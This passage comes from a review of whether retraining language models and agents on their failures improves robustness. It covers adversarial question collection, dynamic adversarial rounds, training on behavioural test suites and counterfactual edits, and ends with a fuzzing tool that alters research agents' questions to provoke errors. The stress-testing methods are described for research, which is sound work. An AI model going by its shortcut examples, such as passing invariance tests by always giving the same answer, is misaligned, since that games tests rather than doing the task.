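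One response is to look for harmful types of transformation instead of collecting individual failures. *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024) counts each type of transformation that can make a network err as one error, however many failing images it produces. It reports that fine-tuning on the transformations it found made networks more resilient to different transformations. Counting errors this way should at least stop a tool from using all its tests on near-identical images.

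## Controlled experiments on language models

The same doubts about retraining apply to language models, where the failing examples may come from people trying to fool a model, from filled-in templates, or from another language model.

The most careful experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used BERT, RoBERTa and similar language models, which are far smaller than current ones. The scores are out of date, but the experimental designs are still useful for judging newer claims.

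### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples for a model to answer and earn a bonus each time it gets one wrong. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such examples make better training data than ordinary ones.

The researchers showed paid workers the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each, with the answers highlighted in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool the model BERT, try to fool the model ELECTRA, or write questions with no model present. If workers had chosen their own task, those who chose to compete against a model might have been different kinds of writers to begin with. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

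The researchers also matched the training sets passage by passage. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into one training set. Two random questions from the people trying to fool BERT went into a second, and two random ordinary questions went into a third. Each set therefore had about 11,300 questions on the same passages.

The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the reference answers after training on each set, averaged over the tests in each group. The adversarial tests came from an earlier project, and the other twelve tests were public question collections.

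| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Random questions from people trying to fool BERT | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3% | 43.9% |

RoBERTa scored 8.5 points higher on the adversarial tests and 5.9 points lower on the twelve other tests when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. The loss on the twelve would be 7.3 points without DROP, whose makers had also built it adversarially. BERT scored almost 10 points lower on the twelve tests when trained on the questions that had fooled it than when trained on ordinary ones, and it did no better on the adversarial tests on average.

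Developers usually add new examples to the data they already have. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the twelve tests after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered the average to 42.2%, while adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%.

The bonus seems to have changed what people asked. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers avoided asking about dates because BERT answered those questions well. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets fewer examples of a common type. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed. A correct answer counts as a failure when the key is wrong, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

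### Twenty rounds instead of one

One round may also be too few. Writers can keep exploiting the same weakness in a fixed model, but they have to find new weaknesses if developers retrain it after each round. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a sentence definitely follows from a passage. The experiment used only ten passages and compared three ways of collecting sentences: with no model, with one fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. Each method produced 550 sentences per round, and at least three other workers checked every label.

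They then trained RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on 979 sentences that researchers had written about the same ten passages without a model present. Ordinary collection worked best for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored highest, at 84.4%, when trained on the data collected with the updated model, and it made 26% fewer errors than when trained on the ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

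They also trained a different model, ALBERT, on each collection, which shows how much of the gain came simply from having new examples.

| ALBERT's training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing data only | 69.1% |
| Plus ordinary new sentences | 83.1% |
| Plus sentences written against a fixed model | 84.6% |
| Plus sentences written against an updated model | 85.8% |

The last collection gives a gain of 16.7 points without a control, but 2.7 points over ordinary new sentences. This second comparison slightly favours the ordinary sentences because more of them passed the label checks (7,684 against 6,911).

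The advantage did not extend to other texts. On two test collections unrelated to the ten passages, RoBERTa scored about the same as it had before the extra training, whichever new data it trained on.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Wallace and colleagues found a benefit on new sentences about the passages used in training, while Kaushik and colleagues found harm on questions from other sources. Neither found a general benefit on unrelated, non-adversarial text. The number of rounds could help explain why only one found harm, but Wallace and colleagues also had about 700 examples per passage, compared with about three for Kaushik and colleagues, and checked every label. After 20 rounds, training on sentences written against a fixed model also gave better results than training on ordinary ones, so updating the model cannot be the whole explanation.

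Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still considered the adversarial data better value in the long run, because accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off.

### Training on a test suite

A behavioural test suite is a set of short examples that each check one specific ability. HateCheck, a suite for hate-speech detectors, has 3,728 examples covering 29 abilities, such as recognising that a negated hateful statement is not hateful. Its makers grouped the abilities into 11 classes, such as negation, and wrote many of the examples from templates.

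Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT detectors on parts of this suite and tested them on the rest. The detectors improved on abilities left out of training, and improved even more on targeted groups left out of training. The same templates produced the examples for every group, with only the group's name changed, so the second result is unsurprising. When the researchers left out a whole class of abilities, accuracy on that class fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Performance on ordinary tweets fell significantly.

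Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, extended the experiment to three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, recognising when two questions mean the same thing, and finding answers in a passage. They combined the share of suite tests passed, p, with the score on ordinary data, a:

combined score = 2 × p × a ÷ (p + a)

A model that passes 90% of the tests but gets only 60% of ordinary examples right scores 72, so poor performance on ordinary examples lowers the score even when the pass rate is high. The table shows models trained first on ordinary data, then on a mixture of ordinary data and suite tests.

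| What the researchers withheld from training | Sentiment | Same meaning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entire suite (original model) | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Individual tests | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| One ability at a time | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| One class of abilities at a time | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |

For sentiment, these scores imply that the original model passed about 61% of the tests. After training, the pass rate was about 97% on new tests of familiar abilities, 89% on withheld abilities and 72% on withheld classes.

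Withholding individual tests shows whether the model has learned the suite's patterns, which it could do by associating certain words with certain answers. Withholding a category shows whether the training helps with an ability the suite might not cover. In the reading task, nearly all of the 22-point gain disappeared when the researchers withheld one ability at a time, and the model scored lower than the original model when they withheld a class.

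To test whether training on one suite helps with tests that another team wrote differently, researchers would need to train on that suite and withhold the other team's tests entirely. The first row of the table is not such a test, because that model had no suite training. Luz de Araujo and Roth's closest check used ordinary data, where accuracy changed by −0.9 points for sentiment, +0.5 for same meaning and −1.2 for reading. The gains in the table also lack a control, because the original model did not get an equal amount of extra training on ordinary data.

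Sometimes training on one ability directly harms a related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on examples of only one kind may learn to give the same answer whenever two names are swapped and then fail on the other kind.

Training only on the suite, without ordinary data, could make a model much worse at its original task. One reading model's exact-match score on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models had learned to give a useless answer, such as a full stop, to ordinary questions and to tests that only required the answer to stay the same after a harmless edit. Like the stop-sign classifier, they passed those tests by never changing their answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods then available.

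### Small edits that reverse the answer

Researchers can also create training data by editing an example just enough to change its correct answer. For example, if a passage describes a man asleep on a park bench, the statement "The man is outdoors" follows from it, but changing "outdoors" to "indoors" makes the statement contradict the passage. Training on both versions might teach a model which words matter.

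*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared RoBERTa models trained on three datasets: 1,700 original examples, the same originals plus edited versions of them (8,300 examples in total), and 8,300 unedited examples. It tested each model on a collection drawn from ten other sources of text.

Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 unedited examples, so the edits had no advantage over ordinary extra data. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of equal size.

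One test of negation added the phrase "and false is not true" to every sentence, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Models trained on the set with edits did worse on this test than models trained on either alternative. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened an existing association between negative words and contradictions.

This result does not rule out edited data in general. Kaushik and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which it improved performance on text from other sources. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) later found that freer, machine-generated rewrites worked better than minimal edits for training sentiment classifiers, although the rewrites still had to resemble the originals fairly closely. The advantage of freer rewrites fits the idea that minimal edits add too little variety.

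### Newer models and altered prompts

More recent studies fine-tune larger language models on altered instructions. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares original models with copies fine-tuned on altered programming tasks and copies fine-tuned on unaltered ones, a control that many retraining papers omit.

On both altered and unaltered tests, the copies trained on the same kind of task scored highest. Alterations reduced the original models' scores the most, proportionally, followed by those of the copies trained on unaltered tasks, then those of the copies trained on altered tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for some of the gain in robustness, and the altered examples add to it. Not every model responded in the same way.

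*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) offers evidence for the same conclusion from models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. Fine-tuning these models on pairs of unaltered programs alone made them only modestly more robust to altered programs.

Whether the benefit extends to other changes depends on how different those changes are. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer every wording of a prompt with the answer it gives most often across them. This requires no human labels, but it could make the model consistently wrong when the most common answer is wrong. On average, agreement between wordings rose by 11.62% and F1, a measure of correctness, rose by 8.94%, so the method did more than make wrong answers consistent. Agreement and performance also improved on prompt formats withheld from training. This is better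 evidence that the benefit extends to other changes than a test on familiar formats would be, though the new formats are still fairly similar to the old ones.

*CREME* (2025) edits selected layers of a code-writing model instead of fine-tuning it in the usual way. The edits helped with all 20 kinds of prompt change tested, but generally more with added, deleted or altered words than with rephrased sentences.

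### Failures of research agents

Research agents answer a question by splitting it into parts, searching the web repeatedly and combining what they find. In *EMBERS* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues, who are not the team behind LAION-C, applied fuzzing to two such agent frameworks. They first examined 384 failed runs by hand and found that 65.6% of the failures began when the agent misinterpreted the question or split it badly. To provoke similar mistakes, they then wrote nine rules for altering questions or searches, such as replacing a name with an indirect description.

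Their tool starts from questions that an agent has answered correctly in all three attempts. A language model alters each question or one of the agent's searches, and uses web searches to check that the correct answer should stay the same. The researchers ran the tool for 24 hours on each of 16 combinations of framework, model and dataset. An automatic judge counted 8,340 altered inputs that led to wrong answers, 3.21 times as many as the best competing tool found.

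Some of these are not real robustness failures. In a sample of 384 altered inputs, people found that 88.8% kept all the information needed to reach the original answer, and that the automatic judge was right 88.0% of the time. The most productive rule, which makes details of the context less explicit, led to wrong answers 66% of the time. But the most common fault among invalid inputs was the loss of details needed to identify the answer, so some of those wrong answers may come from questions that had become unanswerable.

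Chance also produces some failures. Suppose an agent answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time. It has a 51% chance of answering correctly three times in a row, which puts the question in the pool. It then has a 20% chance of failing the next run even if nobody alters the question. Li and colleagues ran each altered input only once, so chance, rather than the alterations, may have caused some of the 8,340 failures.

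They also used the tool's output for training. They first trained the WebSailor-32B model to imitate recorded runs that started from one dataset, OpenSeeker, and ended in correct answers. They then trained it further with correct runs as good examples and incorrect runs as bad ones. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly in all three attempts on two benchmarks left out of the training.

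| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | 824 | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| FRAMES-ZH | 230 | 60.4% | 69.6% |

Treating the scores before and after as separate samples gives margins of error of about 5 points for FRAMES and 9 for FRAMES-ZH, so chance probably does not explain the improvement. Withholding whole benchmarks is also a harder test than withholding a few examples from the training set. However, FRAMES-ZH consists of questions translated into Chinese, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

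Li and colleagues did not train a control copy of the model on the same number of runs from unaltered OpenSeeker questions, which might have produced the same improvement. They also tested the retrained model only on unaltered questions. It answered those more reliably, but they acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether it does better on altered ones.
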